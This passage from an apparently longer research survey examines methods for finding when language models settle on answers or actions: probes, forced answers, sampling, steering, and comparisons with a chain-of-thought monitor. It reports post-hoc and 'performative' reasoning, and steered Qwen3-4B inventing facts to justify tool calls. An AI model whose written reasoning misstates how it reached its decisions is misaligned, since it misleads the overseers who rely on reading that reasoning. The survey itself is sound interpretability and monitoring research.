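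Ma and Rui's description is the safer one. If someone edited the prompt so that the first line ended in "fear" instead of "fright", the second line would rhyme with "fear", but this wouldn't be evidence that the model had chosen an ending in advance. Patching the last word at every layer does almost the same thing, because whenever the model attends to that position, it reads the state for "fear". A model that improvises would respond in the same way. The result therefore shows where the model gets the sound, but not when it picks the rhyme.

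The changes in the middle of the line are better evidence, but they don't require an early decision either. On reaching "enduring", a model could attend to "brick" and favor a phrase that can end in that sound. This would be lookahead, since a later word is influencing an earlier one, but it would start at "enduring", so the planning horizon would be two words rather than the whole line.

An effect at the line break is harder to dismiss because a line break has no sound of its own, so the model must have moved information there. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found a feature for the "light" family that was active at the line break after the first line but not after the second, when no rhyme was due. This suggests that the model puts the information there for use in the coming rhyme. But a copy of the sound can cue a rhyme without the model having chosen a word. The patching experiments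 on Gemma-3-27B counted any word with the right rhyme as a success, so they can't show that the model had chosen "appear" by the line break. Of the couplet results, only those from Haiku show a particular word at the line break controlling both the ending and the words before it.

Blocking attention can show how much a model depends on looking back at earlier tokens. In Gemma3 27B, Maar and colleagues prevented every later token from attending to the first line's last word, the line break, or both. The model still rhymed well unless both were blocked, so each can substitute for the other. But they blocked attention from the start of the second line, which also prevents the model from using the first line to form a plan. Starting the block a few words into the second line would be more informative. If the model still rhymed, it would have to be carrying the rhyme forward in the hidden states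 of the new line; otherwise, it would probably still be depending on the last word or line break.

The claim that small models plan also depends on how one compares steering across models. Jacopin measured vectors of the kind that Maar and colleagues use and found lengths of 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B, 11.5 in Llama 3.2 3B and 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B. Steering with 1.5 times each vector therefore changes the models' hidden states by very different amounts. Comparing lengths alone isn't fair either, because ordinary hidden states also differ in size between models. Reporting each vector's length relative to the hidden states it modifies, and testing several strengths, would allow a better comparison. Until someone does this, the results are good evidence that steering can redirect rhyme within each model, but much weaker evidence about which model plans more.

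## Finding the point at which an answer or action stops changing

In the couplet experiments, a model could represent a later word while other endings were still possible. When a question has only a few possible answers, researchers can stop the model at successive positions in the text, measure which answer it prefers at each one, and find the point after which that preference no longer changes.

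To find the point at which an answer or action stops changing, researchers compare the probabilities of the possible answers, cut the text short and force an answer, or sample many continuations. Letting the model finish greedily from each position can't reveal this point, because restarting a greedy run only reproduces it. Every restart reaches the same answer, whether each token had a probability of 99% or 51%.

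### Comparing the probabilities of the answers

Zhang and colleagues compared probabilities. At each token, they calculated how likely the model was to continue with a complete answer line, such as "Verdict: yes". For a continuation y with tokens y(1), y(2) and so on, the score is

S(y) = Σ log p(y(i) | text so far, y(1), …, y(i−1)).

If an answer has several accepted wordings, their probabilities are added together. The score for "yes" minus the score for "no" is the difference δ introduced earlier, and it converts directly into a confidence:

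confidence in yes = 1 / (1 + exp(−δ)).

As before, the commitment point is where |δ| is at least 2 (about 88% confidence) and after which the preference no longer changes, even if |δ| later falls below 2. The lead runs from there to onset, the first token at which a simple program can read the answer from the text.

In the main task, Qwen3-4B-Instruct had to determine whether the sum of four numbers was even. It filled in a five-line template with two partial sums, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and the verdict. Over 96 questions, the mean onset was at token 43.1 and the mean lead was 17.4 tokens, so the model committed at about token 25.7 on average. Raising the threshold from 2 to 8 reduced the mean lead only to 13.7 tokens.

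The 17-token lead is measured to the verdict line, but a reader could know the answer earlier. The word "even" or "odd" appears in the line before the verdict, and the last digit of the total reveals the answer before that. In a stricter replication with output formats that the program could always read, the mean lead on this task fell to 3.5 tokens. That is roughly the distance from the word "even" or "odd" to the verdict, so the preference may have become stable only when the model had almost stated the answer. A second task, deciding whether one sum was larger than another, had a longer lead (31.1 tokens in the main experiment and 13.7 in the replication).

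### Settled in retrospect, or known to be settled

This definition of commitment requires knowing the final answer and that the preference never changed again, so it can't be applied while the model is still writing.

Zhang and colleagues tested a simple stopping rule that could run during generation. It stops at the first position where |δ| is at least 2 and the last three preferences agree (or all preferences so far, if there are fewer than three). On the even-or-odd task, the rule stopped almost immediately, an average of 42.9 tokens before the verdict, and its answer matched the model's final answer only 52% of the time, which is about chance. Qwen3-4B-Instruct therefore had a confident preference before it had added anything up, and that preference then switched an average of about four times per run.

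Arbitrary early preferences can also inflate the retrospective lead. About half of them will match the final answer by luck, and if such a preference never changes, the model counts as committed from the start under this definition. A few runs like this could help explain why the mean lead of 17.4 tokens is well above the median of 10. Leaving out runs in which the preference never changed would remove the clearest cases, but also any real early decisions.

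Live detection can work when the format is predictable. In the replication, a rule tuned on some of the even-or-odd runs waited until the response was at least 65% complete. It was right on all 29 remaining runs, on average 6.6 tokens before the verdict. This depends on knowing how long the response will be, which is easy with a five-line template but not with most text.

A stable preference can also be wrong. In the comparison task, Qwen3-4B-Instruct committed to an incorrect answer in eight runs, with a mean lead of 18.6 tokens.

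### Cutting a chain of thought short

Forced answering is more common for long reasoning. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes the basic procedure. After each reasoning step, the researcher inserts the marker that ends the model's reasoning, adds the opening words of an answer, and records what the model writes next. This gives a sequence of answers, starting with the one the model gives without any reasoning.

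Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used this method with gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B-A4B-it on mathematics problems, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. They cut each chain of thought after every sentence and measured the model's confidence p(i) in the first token of its answer after sentence i. The commitment boundary is the sentence that raises this confidence the most:

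i* = the value of i that maximizes p(i) − p(i−1).

Every chain has a largest rise in confidence, even if the answer changes later, so the largest rise doesn't necessarily mark a commitment point. The researchers therefore checked confidence after the rise, and in every chain they analyzed, it stayed above the midpoint between its value without reasoning and its value with the full reasoning.

In gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so a single sentence usually accounted for most of the change. The boundary came after 43 to 68% of the reasoning tokens in this model, depending on the dataset, but after only 13 to 23% in gemma-4-26B-A4B-it.

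These figures describe a selected set of chains. Scalena and colleagues excluded a chain if:

- the model answered correctly without any reasoning
- the full reasoning raised confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5
- at some point the model gave a different answer that began with the same token as the final one, as 420 and 49 both begin with "4"

The first exclusion removes many questions that the model could settle immediately, so the average boundary would probably be earlier if all questions were included. The second ensures that confidence rises a lot somewhere, which makes a sharp boundary easier to find. The third removed about 9% of chains overall but 57% of those from gemma-4-26B-A4B-it on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems.

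The researchers call the reasoning after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning it has little or no effect on the answer. To test this, they changed some numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME 2025 by one to five. When they cut the reasoning at the boundary and changed 20% of the numbers before it, the model kept its original answer in 61% of runs. When they kept the full reasoning and changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, it kept its original answer in 95%. When they changed half the numbers instead, it kept its answer in 27% of runs for changes before the boundary and 72% for changes after it.

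The comparison is not quite fair, because the model had the whole chain in one condition and only the first part in the other. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that a model given a finished chain tends to read off the stated answer instead of retracing the steps. With the full chain, gpt-oss-20b may have kept its answer because the text still contained an intact copy of it. A better test would change the numbers before the boundary and leave the later text in place. Changing half the later numbers altered the answer in 28% of runs, so the later text clearly has some influence.

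A more basic objection to "epiphenomenal" is that when a model checks its work and finds no mistake, the answer stays the same, even though the check could have changed it if there had been a mistake. Cutting the chain of thought before the check therefore can't show whether the check was useful or empty.

Scalena and colleagues also trained probes to recognize from the hidden states whether the model had reached its final answer. The table gives their results, as percentages of chains, on mathematics problems similar to those used for training.

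| Model | Detected | Fired too early | Never fired | Fired exactly at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 92 | 6 | 0 | 27 |
| gemma-4-26B-A4B-it | 62 | 16 | 25 | 15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 98 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

An appendix reports a 95% detection rate for gemma-4-26B-A4B-it with its best settings, so that row is uncertain. The word "detected" also suggests more precision than the probes have. The paper defines detection as the probe firing within two sentences of the boundary, but it also reports a median delay of 19% for Qwen3-14B. That delay is hard to reconcile with 98% detection unless the chains are very short. The first three columns add up to about 100%, which suggests that "detected" includes any chain where the probe fired at or after the boundary.

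The probes are accurate enough to save some computation. Stopping gpt-oss-20b the first time the probe reported a final answer preserved 89% of its full accuracy and saved 39% of the reasoning tokens. Waiting for five such reports in a row preserved 98% and saved 26%.

### An agent choosing its next move

The same method works for actions. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b move through a small maze drawn in text, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. Before each move, the model wrote a chain of thought and then chose left, right, up or down. The researchers stopped the reasoning at up to 80 points per move, usually 20 tokens apart, and measured the probability of each direction when the model had to choose immediately. Their commitment point is the earliest of these points after which the most probable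 direction never changes. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' definition, theirs doesn't require a minimum margin.

Across 1,276 moves, the median commitment point was 49% of the way through the reasoning. In the 753 moves that also had an identifiable written commitment, the preference became stable a median of 523 tokens before that written commitment.

The text may have hinted at the move during the 523 tokens, because a written commitment counted only if a concluding sentence named the final move and no later sentence named a different one. Models often mention a move as a possibility long before that. The first such mention came at a median of 30% of the way through the reasoning, and only 37% of preferences became stable before it. So in most cases the model had already written about a possible move when its preference settled, though not necessarily the one it would choose.

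The preferences settled gradually. The average probability of the eventual move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The preferred move changed an average of six times per decision before commitment, so this rise didn't come merely from averaging runs that each had one sudden jump. In 8.9% of cases where the eventual move already had a probability above 0.9, the preference still changed at least once afterward.

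This looks very different from the sharp boundary in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, although both studies used gpt-oss-20b. Part of the difference may be real, since a maze offers several reasonable moves while a mathematics problem has one correct answer, but the methods also contribute to it. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* places the boundary at the largest rise in confidence and includes only chains with a substantial rise, which makes a sharp boundary more likely to appear. The maze study counts every change in the top choice, however small the margin, which makes the process look more gradual.

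Added text could also easily overturn a stable preference. Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence saying that the second most probable move was correct. When the eventual move had a probability below 0.7, the model always switched to the suggested one. When that probability was 0.95 or higher, it still switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases overall. So commitment here means that the model's own reasoning would not have changed its choice, though new text still could.

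### What a forced answer can distort

A forced answer is what the model would say if it had to answer now, which is not necessarily an answer it had already reached. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reasoning Theater* that the model runs a few more times while it processes the added prompt, and can combine information from all the earlier text during those runs. On an easy question, it might work out the answer only then.

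Their comparison with probes suggests that this is not the whole explanation. In DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B, probes and forced answers both predicted the final answer well from early in the reasoning on the fairly easy MMLU questions. On the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, the early predictions from both methods were much less accurate. The probes used only hidden states from the original run, so the added prompt can't have produced their result. But these probes combined hidden states from many positions, and may have computed part of the answer rather than only reading it from those states. Simple linear probes on single positions performed near chance.

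Some models keep calculating when forced to answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) limits most forced replies to 16 tokens and excludes those that continue the reasoning. Without these restrictions, a fresh calculation would count as an answer the model already had. However, the excluded replies probably come mostly from points where the model was not ready to answer, so the remaining replies may make it look more settled than it was.

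Forcing an answer can also hide uncertainty. If the model gives one answer a probability of 40% and another 35%, greedy decoding returns only the first. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe the added phrase as a soft intervention that pushes the model to commit when it might have kept deliberating. Comparing the answers' probabilities avoids this problem, but the result still depends on how the answers are worded. When Zhang and colleagues scored the bare words "yes" and "no" instead of the full answer line, the preferred answer changed at 11% of the positions in one version of their task.

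A forced answer that matches the final one is also only weak evidence that the model had already decided. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), the forecasting model EF-32B was forced to answer without a chain of thought. On 67% of questions, it gave the same answer that it gave most often with reasoning. The model could still have reached those answers independently when it reasoned.

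### Sampling the rest of the response

Sampling continuations avoids the forced answer altogether. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, did this at every token of responses from GPT-3.5:

1. Generate one response greedily and record the probable alternatives at each position.
2. At each position, try up to ten tokens that have a probability of at least 5%.
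3. After each of these tokens, sample 30 continuations and extract their final answers.
4. Average the answers, giving more weight to more probable tokens.

If o(t,w) is the distribution of final answers after token w at position t, the overall distribution at that position is

o(t) = Σ p(w | text before t) × o(t,w).

The researchers then used a statistical model to look for positions where o(t) changes abruptly. In one question about an actress, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until token 34, where GPT-3.5 wrote "Mia" instead of "Robin". From then on, nearly all continuations ended with the wrong answer, Mia Sara. Other changes came at less obvious places. In an arithmetic problem, the most likely answer depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis or wrote "by".

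At least one such change occurred in 63% of problems about joining the last letters of names, but in none of those about tracking a coin. These figures are rough because each task had only 30 questions. The method also takes a lot of compute, using about a million tokens for each response.

Bigelow and colleagues suggest that models may be less committed than people in this respect. Someone who means to say "Billy woke up in a hotel" but says "hole" would probably correct the mistake, whereas a model that samples "hole" might continue with a story about a hole. They didn't test human speakers, however.

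Sampling and forced answering can give opposite results. Suppose a model always solves a certain long multiplication when it writes out the steps, but can't solve it without them. Before the first step, every sampled continuation will reach the same product, so the outcome looks settled. But an answer forced at that point would be a guess. The outcome is predictable because the method is reliable, even though the model has not yet worked out the product.

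Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, used a cheaper version of sampling with sixteen open models of 1.5 to 34 billion parameters. They sampled 16 continuations after every 16 tokens. With p(j,a) as the share of continuations from checkpoint j that end in answer a, their commitment point is

the smallest k for which some answer a has p(j,a) ≥ 0.8 at every checkpoint j ≥ k.

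Higher sampling temperatures delayed commitment on average, and models trained to follow instructions committed earlier than their base versions. But the largest differences were between individual responses from the same model on the same task, so one average commitment point per model leaves out most of the variation.

Small samples can make commitment look later than it is. With 16 continuations, a share of 0.8 requires at least 13 to agree. If the true probability of an answer is a steady 0.9, about 7% of checkpoints will still fall short by chance. Over 20 checkpoints, the chance that at least one falls short is roughly three in four, and this pushes the measured commitment point later. The study's averages also exclude the least settled cases, the responses in which no answer stays above the threshold to the end.

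### Whether steering still works

An outcome that is still open should be easier to change by intervening on the model's hidden states. *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Llama-3.2 3B Instruct. The researchers estimated the distribution of final answers at each token by sampling, then tried to steer the model towards a particular answer from that token onwards. They measured steering success as the increase in how often the model gave that answer.

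In their main example, a book sells at a price that gives a 3% profit. The model could still reach the correct answer until token 114, where it wrote that it would calculate the "loss". After this, most continuations ended in "3% loss", and steering towards "3% profit" went from fairly successful to almost useless. Across positions, steering success correlated at 0.57 with the model's probability of reaching "3% profit" without steering, both on a logarithmic scale.

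This suggests using steering to test whether an answer is settled, but the evidence is limited to four questions, chosen because the model was uncertain about them. The drop may also come from the word "loss" in the text, since the model would have to contradict what it had just written to give the correct answer. Replacing "loss" with "profit" and steering again from the same position would help separate the effect of the text from that of the hidden state.

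Failed steering does not prove that an answer is settled, either. In the maze study, Okcu and colleagues steered the last few reasoning tokens towards a chosen move and succeeded in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random vector. Replacing the hidden states of the last 12 reasoning tokens with those from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of cases at the best layer. The choice could therefore still be influenced to some extent, even though the steering vector failed to do so.

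Zur and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the distribution of final answers without sampling. Probes on Llama's own hidden states had a lower error than probes on Gemma-2 2B's hidden states for the same text (0.11 against 0.19). Gemma serves as a rough text-only baseline because it processes the same text but doesn't produce the answers. Llama's advantage might partly reflect its larger size, and the test covered only ten questions. If the probes work more widely, they could estimate how uncertain an outcome is with much less computation than sampling.

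### When the answer comes before the text in front of it

All these methods assume that a model writes from left to right. Diffusion language models start with a row of blank positions and fill them in over many steps, in almost any order, so the last line of a response can become final before the first.

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Answer First, Reason Later*, count a token as committed once the model fills it in and never blanks it again. On mathematics problems with space for 512 tokens, LLaDA-8B committed to its answer before at least half of the reasoning that precedes it in the text in 73.9% of responses. Dream-7B usually filled in the reasoning first. With space for 1,024 tokens, however, LLaDA-8B filled in only about 2% of its reasoning after the answer.

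A model's preference for a token can settle before the token is final. *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding* (2025) found that the correct answer was often LLaDA-8B's top candidate well before the model finished filling in the response, and that adding an answer prompt at the end made this happen much earlier. For diffusion models, "ahead" can mean further along in the text or earlier in the filling process, so anyone reporting a planning horizon has to specify which they mean.

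## Testing whether a decision precedes the written reasoning

On maze moves and many mathematics problems, models settle on a move or answer partway through their chains of thought. Some researchers claim that models commit much earlier, choosing an answer or action before they write any reasoning. A model that does this and then reasons for 1,000 tokens has committed at least 1,000 tokens ahead, compared with about eight in the couplets. Most of the evidence for this claim comes from the hidden state at the last token before the reasoning starts, but other studies of similar models find little sign of a decision there.

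### Whether to call a tool

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether a model calls an external tool, such as a weather service, or replies without one. They tested two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on requests from When2Call and from a set built from the BFCL benchmark.

A linear probe on the hidden state just before the reasoning predicted whether the model would eventually call a tool. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random case with a tool call above a random case without one, was over 0.90 for both models on both sets. The AUROC fell about 5% of the way into the reasoning and rose to nearly 1 by the end. The probe's predictions before and at the end of the reasoning agreed in just over 80% of cases.

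The main results include no text-only baseline, which is a serious omission because the prompt text alone could be enough to predict whether the model calls a tool. Some When2Call prompts list no tools, so the model predictably won't call one. The BFCL set combines solvable requests with a separate collection in which the tools don't fit, so a probe could score well by recognising which collection a prompt came from.

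For the causal test, the researchers took hidden states from the same position and computed a steering vector as the difference between the average before a tool call and the average before a reply without one. They added the vector to encourage tool calls and subtracted it to suppress them, using 100 new cases for each direction. According to the abstract, this flipped 7 to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. At full strength with reasoning on, the reported rates range from 11% to 79%. An unrelated vector of similar size flipped none, so the effect depends on the vector's direction.

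However, they applied the vector throughout the prompt and the response, including the tokens where the model chooses its action, so the flips don't show that the state before the reasoning controls the choice. On When2Call, adding the vector flipped 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions with reasoning and 29% without. The rate may be higher with reasoning because a chain of thought gives the vector hundreds more tokens to act on.

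The steered model's reasoning often justified the new action. When a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" and the only tool set the volume, the unsteered model explained that it couldn't play songs. The steered model decided that the user must want the volume at 100. Two other language models classified such changes, and agreed on 58 of the tool calls that steering had added on When2Call. In 53 of these, Qwen3-4B had invented facts or intentions to support the call. Steering that suppressed calls mostly made the model hesitate for longer instead, so "rationalisation" describes only some of the flips. Even in those cases, the vector was acting on the reasoning as the model wrote it, so it could have produced the bad argument directly.

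### Yes-or-no answers and a control for damage

A large enough push in any direction can damage a model and change its answers. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) controlled for this in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. They tested five instruction-tuned models, Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (1.5, 3 and 7 billion), on four kinds of yes-or-no question. The models had to spot anachronisms, check simple logical deductions, judge whether behaviour is acceptable, or judge whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

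The probe read the hidden state at the colon in "Let's think step by step:". Its AUROC was at least 0.98 for anachronisms and social judgements in every model, but only 0.69 to 0.88 for logic. In some models, logic was also the task where reasoning helped most. Reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on logic from 65.4% to 89.6%, but its accuracy on anachronisms by only 0.4 points.

For steering, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's direction w at every token the model wrote. As a control, they used a random vector r with

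r · w = 0 and |r| = |w|,

which has the same length but no component along w. If the flips came only from damage, r should work as well as w. In every model and task, w flipped more answers. The gap was widest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, because random vectors disturbed these larger models less. In the smaller ones, strong random vectors flipped up to about half the answers, as one would expect from a model reduced to guessing between two options.

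The control rules out general damage as the whole explanation, but w could still have acted directly on the final answer because the steering continued through that token, as Cox and colleagues acknowledge. They also argue that the steered models could still reason, because some built coherent arguments on false premises, such as "Lionel Messi is a basketball player". But in a random sample of 200 flipped responses, GPT-5-mini classified 108 as containing false statements and a conclusion that didn't follow from them, and only 47 as containing false premises and a conclusion that did follow.

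### Decisions that appear late

*The Last Word Often Wins* began as a warning about a common test of reasoning, in which researchers corrupt some of the written steps and see whether accuracy falls. On GSM8K arithmetic problems, corrupting the last third of the steps lowered Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy by 76 percentage points. With only the line stating the answer removed, the same corruption lowered accuracy by 4 points, which showed that the test had mostly measured where the answer was written rather than where the model worked it out.

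To find out when the answer becomes available, the study stopped Qwen 2.5 3B after each step of its own reasoning on 200 problems and asked for an answer. Accuracy was 1.5% before any reasoning, 2% after one step, 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% with the full reasoning. Of the 112 problems the model answered correctly with the full reasoning, it could answer only about four (3.5%) after the first step. For Qwen 2.5 7B the figure was 4.1%.

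Models can also decide on an action late in their reasoning. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, had Qwen3-8B read part of a group conversation and decide whether to speak or stay silent. Before the reasoning, their probe for the decision had an AUROC of 0.664, compared with 0.631 for a text-only baseline. The probe's AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, then reached 0.976 at the end. When they fine-tuned the model to decide without reasoning, a probe at the end of the prompt scored 0.997, so the method can detect an early decision when there is one.

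The late jump is harder to interpret. By then, the model may have written that it should stay silent, and the probe could be detecting that sentence. The text-only baseline was given the conversation but not the reasoning, so it can't test this. The flat stretch before the jump is only weak evidence that no decision existed, because linear probes on single positions can miss an answer in a long chain of thought, as they did for Boppana and colleagues.

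### Reasoning that continues after the answer is available

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model keeps deliberating in writing although its final answer is already available internally. To measure this, they compared their probes with a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the reasoning so far and reported whether it pointed to a final answer. They then compared how fast the two accuracies rose:

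performativity rate = average |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 85% to 95% over the whole chain, while the monitor's rises from 25% to 95%. The slopes are 0.10 and 0.70, and the rate is the difference between them, 0.60. The measured rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on the harder GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS 120B, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

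The rate can be near zero even when the probe can read more than the text reveals. If the probe were always 30 points ahead of the monitor, the slopes would be equal and the rate would be zero. A high rate can also come from the monitor's instructions, which let it reply "N/A" when the reasoning didn't yet indicate an answer. This made it less likely to solve the question itself, while the probe could use anything in the hidden states, including cues from the question. A monitor that had to give its best guess at every step would be a fairer comparison, and it would probably be much closer to the probe on easy questions.

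Some of the extra text was informative. Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probe's reading also shifted a lot, though they coincided with the shifts less consistently. These passages are therefore better evidence that the model was uncertain about the question than of exactly when its answer changed.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, made a similar comparison in nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They applied each model's output layer to its intermediate hidden states and counted the model as committed when this gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3. At 61.9% of steps, this measure matched whether the text had already mentioned the correct answer. They attributed 58% of the mismatches to text that continues after the model has settled on an answer.

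The 58% figure probably doesn't count only cases of early commitment. The definition covers any mismatch during which the internal reading barely moves, so it could include a step where the text has mentioned the right answer but the reading is still low, which is the opposite of early commitment. The method also tracks only the correct answer, so it misses cases where a model commits early to a wrong one.

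### Why the studies disagree

Differences between tasks explain most of the conflict. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* ran its forced-answer test on the same models with four kinds of task. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the answer stayed the same from before the reasoning began until it ended.

| Task | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPT-OSS-20B, high effort |
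|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting a tool | 97.7 | 99.0 | 87.3 |
| Multiple choice | 58.6 | 67.9 | 56.1 |
| Writing a search query | 53.5 | 60.1 | 74.7 |
| Numeric answer | 19.4 | 31.2 | 9.9 |

Tool selection and numeric answers differ by 68 to 78 points within each model, while the three models differ by at most 21 points on either task. The study's headline figure, that Qwen3-4B's answer changes in only 32% of queries, averages over these tasks, so a set with more arithmetic and fewer tool choices would have produced a much higher percentage. The figure also appears to exclude brief changes that soon reversed, because the unsmoothed data give about 37%.

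The tasks seem to differ in whether the written steps perform computation that the model can't do without them. In the parity task, for example, no answer was readable until the model had counted the last digit. Difficulty doesn't fully explain the difference. The study also tested Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, where accuracy was 5.2%, and the AIME 2026 mathematics problems, where it was 72.7%. The answer never changed on 39% of the exam questions but on only 27% of the AIME problems. A model can keep the same wrong answer throughout because its reasoning makes no progress.

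The results from Li and colleagues also vary more by task than by model. Averaged over the nine models, agreement between the internal reading and the text ranged from 0.27 on ProsQA, a planning task, to 0.78 on GPQA-Diamond. Averages for individual models ranged from 0.50 to 0.73. But models with similar averages can still differ widely on a single task. On MMLU-Pro, agreement was 0.13 in Gemma 3 27B and 0.92 in a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

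The effect of model family is hard to isolate because the studies also differ in method. Cox and colleagues repeated their experiments on GPT-OSS-20B, which was trained to reason at length. Their probe did worse than in the other models on every task except anachronisms, and steering had almost no effect even on that task. They suggest that reasoning models depend more on what they write. But Esakkiraja and colleagues were able to steer two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They left GPT-OSS-20B out of their steering experiments because they thought its architecture, in which each token uses only some of the network, needed a different technique. Steering could therefore have failed in GPT-OSS-20B because the method didn't suit the architecture.

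Size has a clearer effect within one model family. Boppana and colleagues found that on MMLU, probes could decode the final answer earlier in the reasoning of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 than in that of its smaller distilled versions. Probe accuracy for the 1.5-billion-parameter version started near chance. Larger models can presumably answer more of the questions without reasoning first.

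The choice of cases probably accounts for much of the contrast between the two studies of actions. Both used Qwen3 models of similar size, and both tested whether the model would act. Mendi and Bent compared only conversations of the same type, such as those containing a factual error. When they mixed these with ordinary conversations, the probe seemed to predict the decision better before the reasoning, because it could distinguish the two sources. The tool-call experiments have this kind of mixture built in. Some of the difference may still be real, since it is often obvious whether a tool fits a request, while deciding whether to interrupt takes more judgement. Mendi and Bent did find a modest early signal beyond the text when they used complete conversations instead of short reconstructed ones.

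Selection also affects the under-5% result from the arithmetic problems, because the measure counts only answers that turned out correct. Qwen 2.5 3B got 44% of its final answers wrong, and the measure would miss any of those that the model settled on immediately.

### A leaning or a commitment

An early reading can predict the final answer well while the model is still open to changing it. Write A(0) for the answer the model favours before reasoning and A(n) for its final answer. The overturn rate is

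share of cases in which A(0) ≠ A(n).

If two answers are equally common, an arbitrary A(0) gives a rate of 50%. A clearly lower rate shows that the model at least leans toward an answer. Evidence of a commitment requires a rate close to zero, even when the reasoning gives the model grounds to change its answer.

By this measure, Qwen3-4B is close to committed when it selects a tool, since its choice changed at any point in only 2.3% of cases. It plainly isn't committed to its initial numeric answers, because stopping it before any reasoning lowered accuracy by 60 percentage points, which means the reasoning changed at least 60% of those answers. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell by 14.6 points, so the reasoning changed at least about 15% of initial answers. For the decision whether to call a tool at all, the early and late probe readings disagreed in just under 20% of cases. That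 figure includes both real changes in the decision and probe errors, but it is too high to treat the early reading as a settled decision.

The overturn rate may also be low only because the model's reasoning never went against the leaning. Cox and colleagues tested this by changing the reasoning. For each model and task, they took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly and replaced its reasoning with either an ellipsis or a misleading version. GPT-5 wrote the misleading versions by making small edits that implied the opposite answer without stating it. The table shows the range across the five models.

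| Task | Probe AUROC before reasoning | Answers changed when reasoning removed | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social judgements | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sport | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logic | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

Questions about anachronisms most clearly show the difference between leaning towards an answer and committing to it. The probe predicted the answer almost perfectly, and the models rarely needed their reasoning to reach it, yet misleading reasoning changed more than half the answers in every model. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as formed early but still possible to override, which fits "leaning" better than their own term, "pre-committed". Social judgements come closer to commitment, at least in the models where misleading reasoning changed only 10 to 18% of answers.

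Removing the reasoning can overstate how often a model decides before it reasons. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed none of Qwen 2.5 3B's 50 logic answers. In a separate comparison, however, reasoning raised the model's accuracy on this task from 72.4% to 83.2%, which implies that at least 13% of its correct answers depended on reasoning. The two tests used different prompts, and the prompt with the ellipsis still contained worked examples of reasoning, which may have helped the model work out the answer just before giving it.

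In the conversation task, the same kind of test instead overstates how much the content of the reasoning matters. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B decides to speak almost every time, so disrupting the reasoning changes many decisions regardless of its content. Mendi and Bent therefore compared two conditions. Replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3% of decisions, while keeping the first half changed 27.7%. The difference of 12.6 percentage points is a better estimate of how much the content of that first half mattered.

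Testing with misleading reasoning introduces its own bias, because some models follow whatever they have just read. *The Last Word Often Wins* gave models correct arithmetic steps followed by a wrong final answer. Qwen 2.5 7B repeated the wrong answer on all 200 problems in one version of the test and on 59% in another. In the second version, the rate fell to 2% when the wrong answer appeared in a heading before the question instead of on the last line. Qwen 2.5 32B followed a wrong last line only 1% of the time. Cox and colleagues gave misleading reasoning to five models with at most 9 billion parameters, so larger models might keep the same early answers much more often.

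## How planning scope has been measured in human speakers

Planning scope is how much of an utterance a speaker has prepared when they start to speak. Researchers can rewind a language model to any token and read its hidden states, but psychologists can't do this with a speaker, so they have to infer planning scope from slips of the tongue, eye movements and, most often, onset latency, which is the time from seeing a stimulus to starting to speak.

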